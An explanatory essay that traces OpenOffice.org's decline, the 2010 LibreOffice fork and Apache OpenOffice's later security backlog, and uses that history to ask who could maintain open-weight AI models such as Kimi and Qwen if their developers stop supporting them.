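# From OpenOffice to LibreOffice: what an abandoned open-source project predicts about maintaining open-weight AI models

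## What does it mean to maintain software, and what would it mean to maintain a model?

OpenOffice.org was a free office suite, with a word processor, a spreadsheet and a presentation program, and anyone could copy and change its source code. In 2010 most of its outside contributors left the project, which Oracle owned, and started a rival version called LibreOffice. Linux systems soon shipped LibreOffice instead of OpenOffice.org. Companies such as Alibaba, Meta and Moonshot AI publish open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and run, and any of them may likewise stop supporting its models one day. Whether outsiders could then take over depends first on what there is to maintain.

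### Source code and the people who look after it

Programmers write software as source code, which is human-readable text in a programming language. A compiler translates that text into instructions for a processor, and most users receive only those instructions. Anyone who wants to change how the program behaves needs the source code, because the instructions are very hard to read or edit.

In an invented example, a word processor crashes whenever someone opens a document containing a table with no columns. A user reports this on the project's public bug list. A developer opens the same document, gets the same crash, and traces it to a line of source code that divides the width of the page by the number of columns, which here is zero. She adds a line that checks for zero columns and records the change as a commit, which contains the altered lines, her name, the date and a short explanation.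 A second developer reads the commit and accepts it into the project's main copy. The steward (the company or foundation that owns the project's name, runs its servers and decides what to release) then publishes a corrected version. A correction like this to something already released is called a patch.

Many Linux users still do not have the fix, because they get their software from a distribution, an organisation such as Debian or Ubuntu that packages thousands of programs and sends out updates. A Debian packager takes the patch from the original project, which Debian calls the upstream, applies it to Debian's copy and puts the result on Debian's servers. The user's computer gets it with the next batch of updates. The person who reported the crash did nothing further to get the fix and probably could not name the developer who wrote it. If Debian's packagers switched to a different upstream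 for their word processor, that person would get the new version through the same updates.

A project can outlive its steward because of its licence, the legal terms for using its code. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a Harvard lecture by a researcher who has helped build such models, lists the freedoms that the free-software movement asks for, which are to run a program for any purpose, to study and change it, to redistribute it, and to share modified versions. Some licences, such as the GPL, require anyone who distributes a changed version to keep it free as well. Permissive licences, such as MIT and Apache, let companies build closed products from the code. Under either kind, people who disagree with the steward can copy all the source code and develop it independently as a fork. The licence normally gives them no right to the project's name, so they have to choose a new one.

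### Weights and what people make from them

An AI model has source code too, but not much of it, and most of its behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers it uses to predict what text should follow the text it receives. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI released in November 2026, has about 2.8 trillion weights and uses roughly 104 billion of them at a time, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *月之暗面开源Kimi K3.1 Pro，登顶Agent Arena开源模型榜* (2026).

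Nobody types these numbers in. A training program starts from random ones, has the model predict the next word of a passage, measures how wrong the prediction was, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error:

new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the error with respect to that weight)

The program repeats this over trillions of words. Developers then train the model further, on worked examples and graded attempts, so that it follows instructions, writes usable code and refuses dangerous requests. When a finished model misbehaves, a maintainer cannot expect to find a single faulty part to correct, like the line of code that divided by zero. The usual way to change what a model does is to train it more.

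Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a comparatively small amount of data, producing a derivative model. 吴 (2026), in *综述｜中国开放权重模型加速融入全球AI产业链*, a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes one by Harvey, an American company that sells AI to lawyers. Harvey trained Kimi K3 for about two months in some 1,750 simulated legal work settings. The resulting model, Tenet, fully completed nearly twice as many general legal assignments as the original. The company behind the code editor Cursor went further with the older Kimi K2.5, continuing its basic training on a large body of code before any finer adjustment. People also make derivatives by merging, which in its simplest form averages the weights of two models that share an ancestor.

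Quantisation makes a model smaller by storing each weight less exactly. Developers often publish weights at 16 bits each. A conversion program can divide a block of weights by a common scale, round each result to one of sixteen whole numbers, and store those numbers in four bits each, along with the scale. This shrinks a model with 27 billion weights, such as Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, from 54 gigabytes to about 14, small enough for a good home computer, but usually makes it somewhat less accurate. The quantised copy is a separate file, so if the developer later publishes corrected weights, someone has to run the conversion again.

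Most of these files sit on model hubs, which are sites for uploading and downloading weights. The main one, Hugging Face, now holds more than 3 million public models, and people have built over 170,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen family alone, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026). Hardly anyone uses most of these models. According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), an account of Hugging Face's summer report, 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5%, or about 44,000 models, accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. If the rest are abandoned, very few users are affected.

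To run a model, a user needs a runtime, which is software such as llama.cpp or vLLM that loads the weights and does the arithmetic on a particular kind of chip. Runtimes have source code, commits and bugs like any other program, and outsiders can fork them. Many people never handle a runtime or a weights file, because a hosting company runs the model and sells them access. Moonshot had reason to welcome such companies, because three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, it stopped taking new subscriptions for lack of computing capacity. Krywko (2026) pointed out in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that releasing the weights would let other organisations host and modify the model.

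Companies and journalists often call these models open source, but in AI the phrase mostly means open weights, as People's Daily explains in *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). Lambert keeps "open source" for fully open models, whose developers also release the training data and training code. EleutherAI's Pythia and Ai2's OLMo are examples. NVIDIA's Nemotron falls in between because it comes with much of its data but not all. Few prominent models are fully open. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none includes the account of its training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition asks for. However, a Swiss public consortium has published a model with its weights, data and training code.

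Someone who has only a model's weights can maintain it better than a user can maintain a compiled program, but not as well as a programmer can maintain software with its source code. She can fine-tune the model, but she can't correct a mistake in the training data or code and train it again. Most people couldn't afford to retrain it even if they had the data and code.

The legal position is also less settled than in software. DeepSeek publishes under the permissive MIT licence, while companies that sell access to Kimi K3 or Meta's Muse Spark Open need a separate agreement if they earn above a set revenue. Lambert notes that many such terms have never been tested in court. Open-source licences rest on copyright, and according to RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, it is still legally undecided whether copyright applies to weights.

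### Who releases open weights in late 2026

Chinese companies release most of the strongest open-weight models: Moonshot with Kimi, Zhipu with GLM, DeepSeek, Alibaba with Qwen, and Xiaomi with MiMo. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index in October, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Agent Arena, which ranks models on users' own long tasks, put it first among open models but thirteenth overall. Hugging Face's autumn report estimates that open models lag closed ones by two to five months. The strongest American open model is Muse Spark Open, which Meta released in October after a period of keeping its best models closed. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) places it behind Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. NVIDIA and Thinking Machines Lab also publish large open models. RedMonk describes open weights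 as "a tactic, not a business model". NVIDIA releases them to sell chips and Alibaba partly to sell cloud services, and a company can stop releasing them when doing so no longer helps its business.

### Three kinds of maintenance

Software does not wear out, but it needs work for as long as people use it. Swanson (1976), in *The Dimensions of Maintenance*, divided that work into corrective, adaptive and perfective maintenance. The international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Software engineering — Software life cycle processes — Maintenance* (2021), keeps all three and adds preventive maintenance, which corrects faults before they appear in use, and additive maintenance, which improves software by adding new functions.

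Corrective maintenance repairs problems that someone has discovered, such as the crash on the empty table. For a model, the problem might be that it explains how to make a poison when the request is phrased oddly. A maintainer would collect requests of this kind, fine-tune the model to refuse them, check that it still answers ordinary chemistry questions, and upload new weights. The checking takes more work than it does for the word processor, because a line that tests for missing columns is unlikely to break the spell-checker, but fine-tuning can change weights that the model uses for everything else it does.

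A quicker remedy is a filter that blocks the odd phrasing before it reaches the model. This would fit the ISO/IEC/IEEE definition of emergency maintenance, an unscheduled change that keeps a system running until a proper correction is ready and that may restrict the system's inputs or outputs. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because people would run it without the company's own safeguards. In the model card that Lambert quotes, Meta still recommends that they add guardrails suited to their use. New weights and an added filter are both safety patches, changes to a released model or to what surrounds it that are meant to remove a harmful behaviour.

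Adaptive maintenance keeps a product usable when its surroundings change. The standard's example is an operating system upgrade that forces changes in applications. A model's weights stay the same, but the software and hardware around them change. Runtimes drop old file formats, new chips are designed for different arithmetic, and programs that call the model are written for newer tool-use conventions. The model's knowledge stops at the date of its training data, while its users go on asking about the present. A way round its refusals that nobody had found at release may be common knowledge a year later, which makes the model more dangerous even though its weights are the same.

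Outsiders already do a lot of adaptive work on models. 华尔街见闻 reports that most of the American open models with over 100 billion weights that appeared in the first seven months of 2026 were Chinese models that someone had fine-tuned, quantised, converted to another format or fitted to particular hardware. NVIDIA and AMD each uploaded more than 200 models in that time, many tuned to their own chips. Chip makers do this to show off their hardware, so their work is weak evidence that anyone would correct a safety fault in the same models.

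Perfective maintenance makes a product better than it was. Moonshot, as steward, did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, describes the model as July's Kimi K3 with further training, and its net improvement score on Agent Arena rose from 0.9% to 5.1%. Harvey, an outsider, did this kind of maintenance for one profession with Tenet. More generally, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, find that gains in capability increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training.

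Benet Lientz and Swanson surveyed 487 companies in the late 1970s and found that 65% of software maintenance time went to improvements, or "perfective" work, and only 17% to fixing bugs. These figures are reported in DZone's *Lientz and Swanson on Software Maintenance*, which also complains that researchers still use such old data for lack of anything newer. Open-source projects today may divide their time quite differently. If maintaining models is at all similar, though, users who lose a steward mostly lose improvements, which they can get by switching to a newer model. Those who stay with the old one, because they have built a product on it or cannot run anything larger, still need its faults corrected.

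### The five steps from OpenOffice.org to LibreOffice

Users of OpenOffice.org got maintained software through five successive steps. An abandoned model would need a counterpart to each step, and if any one failed, its users would be left with the faults they already had.

1. The steward withdraws. It may close the project, stop paying developers, or lose the people who did the work. A model's developer may publish nothing further for that model, or take the weights down from the hub.
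2. Capable contributors exist outside the steward. Some people who do not work for it already know the code well enough to repair it. With a model, they would need to know how to retrain it without spoiling what it does well.
3. They can take everything they need. In software this means the source code and its history of commits, under a licence that permits a fork. When a developer has published only weights, the training data and the training code stay behind.
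4. Distributors move users to the fork. Debian or Ubuntu replaces one package with another, and users follow without having to decide anything. The nearest counterparts for models are the hubs, the hosting companies and the programs that download a model on the user's behalf.
5. Fixes then reach those users. A patch to the fork goes out with the ordinary updates. A person who runs a quantised copy of a derivative on a laptop gets a fix only if someone carries the correction over to that derivative, someone converts the result, and the new file then finds its way onto the laptop.

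## How did OpenOffice.org lose its developers to LibreOffice?

In the five steps above, outsiders take over after the steward withdraws, but with OpenOffice.org the order was nearly reversed. The outsiders announced LibreOffice in September 2010, while Oracle was still paying people to develop OpenOffice.org, and Oracle gave up about half a year later. The outsiders could move first because some of them had been maintaining their own modified version of the suite for years.

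### A free office suite with one owner

OpenOffice.org began as StarOffice, an office suite made by StarDivision, a German company that Marco Börries founded in 1985. Sun Microsystems, an American server maker, bought the company in 1999, reportedly because that cost less than buying Microsoft Office for Sun's 42,000 employees. Sun published the source code as OpenOffice.org in October 2000 and released version 1.0 in the spring of 2002. It kept selling StarOffice, now built from the same code, and let IBM use the code in a closed-source product called Lotus Symphony.

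Sun could do this because it held rights that nobody else had. From version 2.0, in 2005, the suite's only public licence was the LGPL, which like the GPL requires changed versions to stay free. Outside contributors had to sign an agreement that made Sun joint owner of the copyright in their work. *Oracle donates OpenOffice.org to Apache* (Edge, 2011) explains that Sun could therefore license the whole suite however it liked, including for closed products, while everyone else had to follow the LGPL.

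Contributors also complained that Sun was slow to accept their work. Kohei Yoshida, a programmer at the Linux company Novell, wrote a spreadsheet solver, which works out the input values that give a desired result. He added it to a side branch of the code at the end of 2006, and Sun rejected it about a year later. Michael Meeks, who led Novell's work on the suite, described the case on his blog, *Stuff Michael Meeks is doing* (Meeks, 2008). Novell had fifteen engineers on OpenOffice.org, but much of what they wrote never reached Sun's copy.

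Meeks and Yoshida used the project's change records to count active developers, defined as those who added or changed at least a hundred lines in a given month. The number peaked at around 70 in late 2004 and had fallen to 24 by October 2008, the lowest on record, while the Linux kernel, a project of similar size, had nearly 300. Sun's staff often committed outsiders' patches under their own names, so the method undercounts outsiders. Meeks also worked for a company that wanted Sun to give up some control of the project. Sun replied with more favourable statistics but conceded that it was fixing fewer of the reported issues, according to the Linux Foundation (2009).

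Meeks wanted Sun to step back from the project and put the active developers in charge, a position Galoppini recounts with approval in *OpenOffice.org Success*. The news site OSNews reported that he also called for a more independent foundation and looser copyright rules. This was half a year before Oracle offered to buy Sun.

### The altered version that distributions already shipped

Novell kept its unaccepted work in a collection of patches called ooo-build. Programmers at Ximian, a Linux company that Novell later bought, had started it in 2003 because OpenOffice.org was hard to compile on Linux. Packagers downloaded Sun's source code, applied the patches and compiled the result. Besides fixes, the collection came to include features such as Yoshida's solver and better support for Microsoft's file formats.

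In October 2007 Novell began releasing the patched suite as a separate product called Go-oo. SUSE, Debian and Ubuntu based their packages on it instead of Sun's unmodified code, so many Linux users were running Go-oo, probably without knowing it. By then, its developers had compiled, tested and released the entire suite many times. But they still depended on Sun, because each version of Go-oo was Sun's latest release with patches added.

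Go-oo never attracted the whole community. Some free-software supporters distrusted it because Novell had signed a partnership with Microsoft in 2006. They also objected that parts of Go-oo used Mono, a Novell-controlled version of Microsoft technology that critics thought might infringe patents. Moving to a fork that belonged to Novell would also have meant replacing one corporate owner with another.

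### Oracle arrives, and the contributors leave

Oracle announced in April 2009 that it would buy Sun. In October, while European regulators were still examining the deal, Sun said it would cut up to 3,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce, as DW's *Blaming Brussels* (2009) reported. In December, *Sun Reductions Will Hit Open Source Efforts*, an InternetNews article, described layoffs among people who worked on open-source projects, including the MySQL database. These cuts came before the fork, but they affected the whole company, so they are weak evidence that the office suite in particular lost staff. After completing the purchase in January 2010, Oracle assigned fewer developers to OpenOffice.org. It did not lay off the rest of the team until April 2011, more than six months after the fork.

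The contributors had made their decision well before that. *A brief history of LibreOffice*, by Vignoli, one of the fork's founders, dates it to a community conference in Orvieto, Italy, in November 2009. Oracle sent a single representative, who had almost no budget and talked vaguely about making money and changing the brand. Early in 2010 the French and German language communities began planning a fork with some independent developers and some from SUSE, and the group soon held weekly conference calls. At the project's next conference, in Budapest, leading members skipped the evening cruise and met in a restaurant to settle the details of a new foundation. Vignoli was writing more than a decade later, knowing the outcome, but the speed of what followed fits his account of long preparation.

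On 28 September 2010 the group announced The Document Foundation and released a test version of its suite. The foundation invited Oracle to join and to donate the OpenOffice.org name, and said the suite would be called LibreOffice in the meantime (The Document Foundation, 2010). The announcement included statements of support from Google, Novell, Red Hat and Mark Shuttleworth, the founder of Canonical. Shuttleworth promised that future releases of Ubuntu would include LibreOffice, so the fork had a large distributor on its first day.

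Oracle at first took this calmly. "The beauty of open source is that it can be forked by anyone," it said in a statement quoted in Silicon UK's *Oracle Shifts OpenOffice.org To Full Open Source*, adding that its own focus was on Linux and MySQL. In October it told members of the project's Community Council who had joined the foundation to leave either the council or the foundation, according to *LibreOffice and Apache OpenOffice.org one year later* (Brockmeier, 2011). A timeline in OSNews' *Oracle Calls It a Day, Gives OpenOffice to Apache Foundation* shows that 33 developers had left OpenOffice.org by 1 November.

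On 15 April 2011 Oracle announced that it would stop selling its commercial version of OpenOffice.org and hand the project to the community. In the press release, its chief corporate architect, Edward Screven, said that a non-commercial organisation could manage the suite better. Weber (2011) reprinted the release in *Oracle's OpenOffice Announcement translated to plain English* and commented that Oracle couldn't make any money from the suite. InfoQ (2011) reported that month that LibreOffice had been developing faster than Oracle's version, and traced Oracle's delays to before the takeover. The fork may well have hastened Oracle's exit, since Oracle had less reason to keep paying for a free product after losing its outside contributors and Linux distributors.

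### How LibreOffice reached Linux users

The foundation released LibreOffice 3.3, its first stable version, on 25 January 2011, four months after the split. By its own count, it had grown from fewer than twenty developers to well over a hundred. Vignoli says the developers built the release on Go-oo's code, which contained years of improvements that Sun had not accepted. He admits that the early versions were unstable and that the developers needed years to clean up the code.

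Ubuntu had confirmed by 24 January that it would use LibreOffice, the day before that release and almost three months before Oracle gave up. In March Novell began selling support for LibreOffice to businesses as the successor to its own edition of OpenOffice.org. By 8 June, Edge reported, most major distributions had switched or planned to, and in September Brockmeier wrote that most if not all of them had done so without serious trouble. Linux users got LibreOffice when they upgraded to the next version of their system.

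Linux distributions risked little by switching to LibreOffice. They had been shipping Go-oo, which shared many developers and much of its code with LibreOffice, so moving to Oracle's version would have been a bigger change. Several of the companies behind the distributions also backed the foundation and employed people who worked on the suite.

But distributions only serve Linux users. Edge notes that the vast majority of OpenOffice.org users had Windows or a Mac, where no packager could swap one suite for the other. These users had to hear about LibreOffice, find its website and install it themselves, and Oracle still owned the OpenOffice.org name, the only one they knew. The fourth of the five steps therefore worked very well, but only for a minority of users.

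Money came in quickly too. In February 2011 the foundation asked for the €50,000 that it needed to set itself up as a legal body in Germany, and more than 2,000 people gave it that sum in eight days. However, €50,000 would not have paid a team of programmers for long, and most of the programming came from companies. Brockmeier gives the shares for version 3.4.2, which appeared in the summer of 2011 and contained more than 23,000 commits from about 300 contributors:

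| Source of the contributions to LibreOffice 3.4.2 | Share |
|---|---|
| SUSE | about 25% |
| OpenOffice.org, attributed to Oracle | about 25% |
| Red Hat | about 20% |
| Contributors outside the large companies | about 25% |

Oracle's quarter was work that the LibreOffice developers had copied from OpenOffice.org. The fork still relied partly on Oracle's developers, and it lost that source of work when Oracle dismissed them.

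### Oracle's gift to Apache and the one-way licence

On 1 June 2011 Oracle offered the OpenOffice.org name and code to the Apache Software Foundation, an American non-profit best known for its web server, although many people had hoped they would go to The Document Foundation. Oracle said that Apache's model let companies and volunteers work together, according to eWeek's *Oracle Donates OpenOffice.org Open-Source Project to Apache*. Edge suspected ill feeling between Oracle and the people who had left, and thought that Oracle might also have had contracts with IBM that called for a permissive licence. IBM welcomed the donation in three blog posts at about the time it became public, and was to supply most of the new project's full-time staff at the start.

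Apache releases all its projects under the permissive Apache License. Oracle could let Apache do this with OpenOffice.org because the old agreement that had helped to drive outside developers away had also made Sun, and then Oracle, joint owner of every contribution. Without that agreement, each contributor would have had to consent.

From then on, code could pass from Apache OpenOffice to LibreOffice but not back. Suppose an Apache developer had fixed the crash on the table with no columns. The Apache License lets anyone use her fix in another program and distribute that program under a different licence, as long as they keep the required notices. The Document Foundation could have copied it into LibreOffice and released the result under the LGPL.

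Suppose instead that a LibreOffice developer fixed the crash and offered his line under the LGPL and the MPL, two similar licences that require anyone who distributes a changed version of the code to publish the changes. If Apache copied the line and released it under the Apache License, a company could put it into a closed product without publishing anything. Only the author could waive that requirement, so Apache's developers would have to ask him or write their own fix.

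The barrier was partly a choice. Edge points out that companies such as Novell, Red Hat and Canonical had made most of LibreOffice's changes and could have relicensed them with a few signatures. Volunteers might not have agreed to relicense theirs. One LibreOffice contributor told researchers in 2012 that the project would lose half of its volunteer developers under a permissive licence, because they did not want to give their work away to a corporation.

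The change of licence also delayed Apache. Its volunteers had to check the rights to the code and deal with components that Apache's rules did not allow, and they released their first version in May 2012, eleven months after the gift. The LibreOffice developers had kept the old licence, so they could carry on working the day they left. The Apache Software Foundation (2011) nevertheless argued that Apache was the way forward because it owned the trademark and the official code. Apache OpenOffice later declined, but it kept the better-known name.

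### Who wrote LibreOffice's code

Jonas Gamalielsson and Björn Lundell, of the University of Skövde in Sweden, studied the fork twice. Their first study, *Long-Term Sustainability of Open Source Software Communities beyond a Fork* (2012), covered every commit in LibreOffice's repository up to December 2011, including those inherited from OpenOffice.org. They recorded each commit's date and the committer's e-mail address, merged addresses that belonged to the same person, and inferred the employer from the e-mail domain.

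OpenOffice.org had 148 committers with 52 affiliations in the fifteen months before the fork, and LibreOffice had 424 committers with 194 affiliations in the fifteen months after it. Most commits before the fork came from addresses that Sun and Oracle staff used, and Red Hat became the largest contributor afterwards. The real growth was probably smaller, because Sun's staff had committed many outsiders' patches before the fork, which hid who wrote them. LibreOffice also kept copying in Oracle's changes after the fork, so some of the 424 were probably Oracle employees who had never joined the project.

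The second study, Gamalielsson and Lundell's *Sustainability of Open Source software communities beyond a fork* (2013), allows a better comparison because it examined the repositories of OpenOffice.org, LibreOffice and Apache OpenOffice separately. It followed the two surviving projects up to May 2013, 33 months after the fork, and sorted nearly 800 people by which of the three projects they had worked on. The table leaves out the 133 who had worked only on OpenOffice.org.

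| Projects worked on | People | Share of LibreOffice's commits | Share of Apache OpenOffice's commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenOffice.org and LibreOffice | 67 | 56.4% | none |
| LibreOffice only | 553 | 37.2% | none |
| All three | 8 | 6.1% | 41.3% |
| LibreOffice and Apache OpenOffice | 17 | 0.3% | 32.1% |
| Apache OpenOffice only | 17 | none | 26.4% |
| OpenOffice.org and Apache OpenOffice | 1 | none | 0.2% |

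Only one person went from OpenOffice.org to Apache without also working on LibreOffice, while 66 people stopped committing to OpenOffice.org, moved to LibreOffice and wrote 58.7% of its commits. Newcomers to LibreOffice were far more numerous but averaged only about 43 commits each, compared with about 540 for the 67 people in the table's first row. LibreOffice gained about twenty new committers a month and lost many of them, and the number active at any time stayed between about 100 and 150.

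LibreOffice gained a group of experienced programmers from OpenOffice.org, but commit counts exaggerate how much of Sun's core team came with them. Gamalielsson and Lundell conclude that LibreOffice attracted OpenOffice.org's most active committers, but their own data make that doubtful for the few most prolific. The top committer of the 67 had made 89,931 commits to OpenOffice.org and made two to LibreOffice, and the top six made only 0.4% of their commits to LibreOffice. Some of these six may have been Sun's release engineers, who by Meeks's estimate made about half of OpenOffice.org's commits by merging other people's work.

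The researchers also interviewed twelve LibreOffice contributors in February 2012, for 8 to 43 minutes each. The interviewees recalled Sun's and Oracle's dominance, having to assign copyright, bureaucracy, and having little influence or fun. One had tried to submit patches to OpenOffice.org but gave up because of the procedures. This agrees with what Meeks wrote in 2008, before there was a fork to justify. However, all twelve had chosen LibreOffice, and the researchers didn't interview people who had stayed with Oracle or stopped contributing.

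### Causes and coincidences

LibreOffice could not have existed without a licence that let people copy OpenOffice.org's code. But anyone could have forked the code since 2000, and the complaints about Sun were also years old. The new factor in 2009 was Oracle's takeover of Sun, which gave the language communities, the independent developers and the Linux companies a reason to act together. They were able to do so through a foundation that none of them owned.

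Go-oo and the paid developers best explain why the fork worked so quickly. Apache received the complete code and the famous name but few of the people who knew the suite, and it took almost three times as long to produce a release, though the licence caused some of that delay. The LibreOffice developers, by contrast, had already been releasing almost the same program for three years and had distributors who wanted it. The nearest equivalent for an AI model would be a company such as Cursor, which already retrains another developer's weights and ships the result in its own product.

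The effect of the licence is harder to judge. LibreOffice's contributors preferred one that kept the code open, and far more of them worked on LibreOffice than on Apache OpenOffice. But between Oracle's exit in April 2011 and Apache's first commits in August, programmers could join only LibreOffice. Some may have joined for that reason and then stayed. Sun's 2009 layoffs look more like a coincidence. So does the 2011 gap, which can't have caused the fork because most distributions had already adopted LibreOffice.

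Others attribute OpenOffice.org's trouble to the structure of its code. The publisher Tim O'Reilly argued in 2026 that projects with a monolithic architecture, such as OpenOffice, never attracted much of a community, because people contribute most readily to a small core that they can extend without asking permission. During the debate over Meeks's figures, Golodh (2008), a reader of the news site LWN, made a similar point in *OpenOffice is for users rather than developers*, writing that the suite was too large and tangled for volunteers to understand before they lost interest.

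LibreOffice started from the same tangled code and still drew 553 new committers in under three years, so the architecture can't have been the main obstacle to joining. The foundation had changed how the project treated newcomers by dropping the copyright agreement, assigning mentors and publishing a list of easy first tasks. It had also begun to simplify the code and the way developers compiled it, which gives O'Reilly's argument some support. More than half of LibreOffice's committers made five commits or fewer, and people who had learned the code at OpenOffice.org still did most of the work.

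## What became of the old project and of the fork?

Apache OpenOffice and LibreOffice are both still available in late 2026. By 2015 nearly all the programmers were working on LibreOffice, and those who remained at Apache have repeatedly left known security flaws unfixed for months or years. LibreOffice is much better maintained, but in 2026 its foundation fell out with Collabora, the company that contributed the most code.

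### Sixteen developers against 268

Four and a half years after the split, LWN's *Weekly Edition for March 26, 2015* (Corbet, 2015) compared the work each project had recorded over the previous year.

| Year to March 2015 | Apache OpenOffice | LibreOffice |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | 381 | 22,134 |
| Developers | 16 | 268 |
| Releases | 2 | 16 |
| Main employers, by share of commits | IBM, at least about 60% | Red Hat, 38%; Collabora, about 30% |

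LibreOffice's most active developer, Caolán McNamara, made 4,307 commits, eleven times as many as all OpenOffice developers combined. Kohei Yoshida, whose spreadsheet solver Sun had once rejected, made 755. Commits are a crude measure because one can change a single letter or thousands of lines. OpenOffice looks busier when measured by changed lines, but one developer made 88% of its 528,000 line changes, mostly by updating translation files.

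Both projects relied on companies. OpenOffice depended on four IBM employees, and Corbet noted that IBM seemed to have been losing interest for some time. LibreOffice had two large backers and many smaller contributors. People whose employer Corbet could not identify made up 82% of its developers and wrote 23% of the commits. In October 2014, some people on OpenOffice's mailing list had worried about the state of the project, and Rob Weir, one of its leading members, had blamed LibreOffice's marketing. Corbet thought the numbers showed a real problem.

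### Published flaws with no fixed version

An office suite needs repairs even if its users want no new features, because they open files that other people send them. A flaw in the code that reads those files can let an attacker write a document that makes the program run his commands. A researcher who discovers such a flaw usually tells the developers privately and gives them time to release a fix before anyone publishes the details. The flaw gets a CVE number, a public identifier that includes the year the number was reserved.

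This only works if the developers can produce a release. On 1 September 2016 Dennis Hamilton, who headed the OpenOffice project at Apache, told its members that they could not always do so. He said they were having to disclose flaws that no update protected against, and called retirement of the project "a serious possibility", according to Linux Magazine's *End of OpenOffice?* Apache's board was also worried and had told the project to report monthly instead of quarterly and to propose a remedy, according to Hamilton's message, quoted in dotat.at's *Contemplating the possible retirement of Apache OpenOffice*. On the users' forum, the moderator Hagar Delest warned that OpenOffice could die without more volunteers, especially C++ programmers.

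Apache did not retire OpenOffice. Version 4.1.4 followed in 2017 and fixed four flaws, but a volunteer named Shanahan was uneasy that changes going out to millions of users had "only been seriously examined by one programmer – even if I'm that programmer" (The Register, *Apache OpenOffice*, 2017). Some repairs took years. Apache OpenOffice says version 4.1.15, released in December 2023, fixed a flaw that had been assigned a tracking number in 2012 and that let a document load outside material without warning.

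In 2025 LibreOffice's developers publicly advised people not to use OpenOffice. They accused Apache of faking activity by changing blank lines and web-page tags. heise online's *Because of security vulnerabilities* found mostly corrected typos and adjusted translations in the recent commits. OpenOffice had received no new features since April 2014. Apache did not answer the accusation but said the project still had an active management committee.

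LibreOffice competes with OpenOffice, but Apache's records support the more serious part of LibreOffice's complaint. Minutes from March 2025 list three flaws in OpenOffice that were over a year old, and earlier minutes suggest that they dated from November 2023 or earlier. The Apache Software Foundation's *Security Team*, from April 2025, gives the same number and adds that the project had not finished assessing several other reports. The team knew of fifteen issues that old across all Apache projects, so OpenOffice had a fifth of them.

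That November, Apache OpenOffice (2025) released version 4.1.16, a security update that fixed seven flaws. The minutes don't list CVE numbers for the three old flaws, so it is hard to tell whether they were among the seven. At least one of the seven was old enough to be one of them. It let a document load remote pages in a frame without asking the user, and Apache OpenOffice's *CVE-2025-64401* matches it to a flaw that LibreOffice had numbered in 2023. Another, which could send a computer's settings to an attacker, is a less likely candidate because LibreOffice had reported it under a 2024 number, as Marchiori (2025) notes in *CVE-2025-64407*.

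The update did not clear the backlog. By June 2026 the Apache Software Foundation had lowered OpenOffice's security rating from amber to red because several issues were again over a year old. The project must have known about these issues well before it released 4.1.16. Apache judged them too minor to justify stopping downloads. The Apache Software Foundation's *board minutes 2026 05 20* (2026) record that OpenOffice had not submitted its report in May.

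### The same flaw in both suites

In October 2026 both projects announced the same flaw. A spreadsheet can contain a block of cells that loads automatically from a database on another computer, and the database file can name Java code that the suite needs to read it. If Java support was on, either suite would download and run that code as soon as the spreadsheet opened, without the warning it shows before running a macro. The researchers who discovered the flaw used it only to open a calculator, and The Hacker News' *LibreOffice and OpenOffice Flaws Let Malicious Spreadsheets Run Code Without Macro Warnings* (2026) reported no known attacks.

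McNamara, who now works for Collabora, wrote LibreOffice's fix. The corrected versions, 26.2.5 and 26.8.0, must have come out before 5 October, the date The Hacker News gives. *LibreOffice project and community recap* (Saunders, 2026) puts the launch of 26.8 around the beginning of September and the release of 26.2.6 in the same month. Many LibreOffice users therefore had the fix about a month before they could have read about the flaw.

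OpenOffice's users had to wait about a month after the announcement. Apache published its notice on 3 October, according to CERT-FR's *Multiples vulnérabilités dans OpenOffice*, a bulletin from the French government's computer security team. The corrected version, 4.1.17, was still in testing then. Until it came out, users could protect themselves only by turning off Java or refusing spreadsheets they didn't trust. Hamilton had described this situation ten years earlier. Apache could not simply copy McNamara's fix, because LibreOffice's licence is stricter than its own.

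Version 4.1.17 came out in early November and fixed thirteen flaws. OpenNET's *В Apache OpenOffice 4.1.17 устранены уязвимости, допускающие выполнение кода* (2026) reports that Apache rated the Java flaw critical, and that six others might also let an attacker run code through a crafted Word, PDF, drawing or font file. In December, CERT-FR's *Vulnérabilité dans OpenOffice* (2026) described another flaw, which affects only versions before 4.1.17. So the project can still fix serious flaws, though slowly.

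OpenOffice will probably have more security flaws to repair. Apache's security team was tracking 209 open issues across all Apache projects in April 2025 and 1,139 in June 2026. AI systems may account for part of the increase, because they have become good at finding flaws in old code. LibreOffice's *Security Advisories* for November 2026 credit Anthropic's AI agents with finding several. OpenOffice contains much of the same code, so anyone who reads LibreOffice's published fix can check whether OpenOffice has the same flaw.

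### Why people still download OpenOffice

LibreOffice 26.8 passed one million downloads in its first week, according to Saunders. OpenOffice had millions of users in 2017, if Shanahan was right. Neither number measures how many people use either suite today. A single user may download every new version, an old copy can stay on a computer for years, and Linux users mostly get LibreOffice from their distribution rather than from the LibreOffice website.

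OpenOffice has lasted in large part because people know its name. Suppose someone with a Windows computer remembers OpenOffice from school and searches for it. She finds Apache's official site, downloads a program that opens her documents, and sees no sign that it has been abandoned. Apache's announcement of version 4.1.16 called it "a leading Open Source office document productivity suite" and said that Windows users could now get it from Microsoft's app store. Technology websites also kept recommending it, according to heise online. If she hears that her version is unsafe, Apache advises her to install a newer version of OpenOffice.

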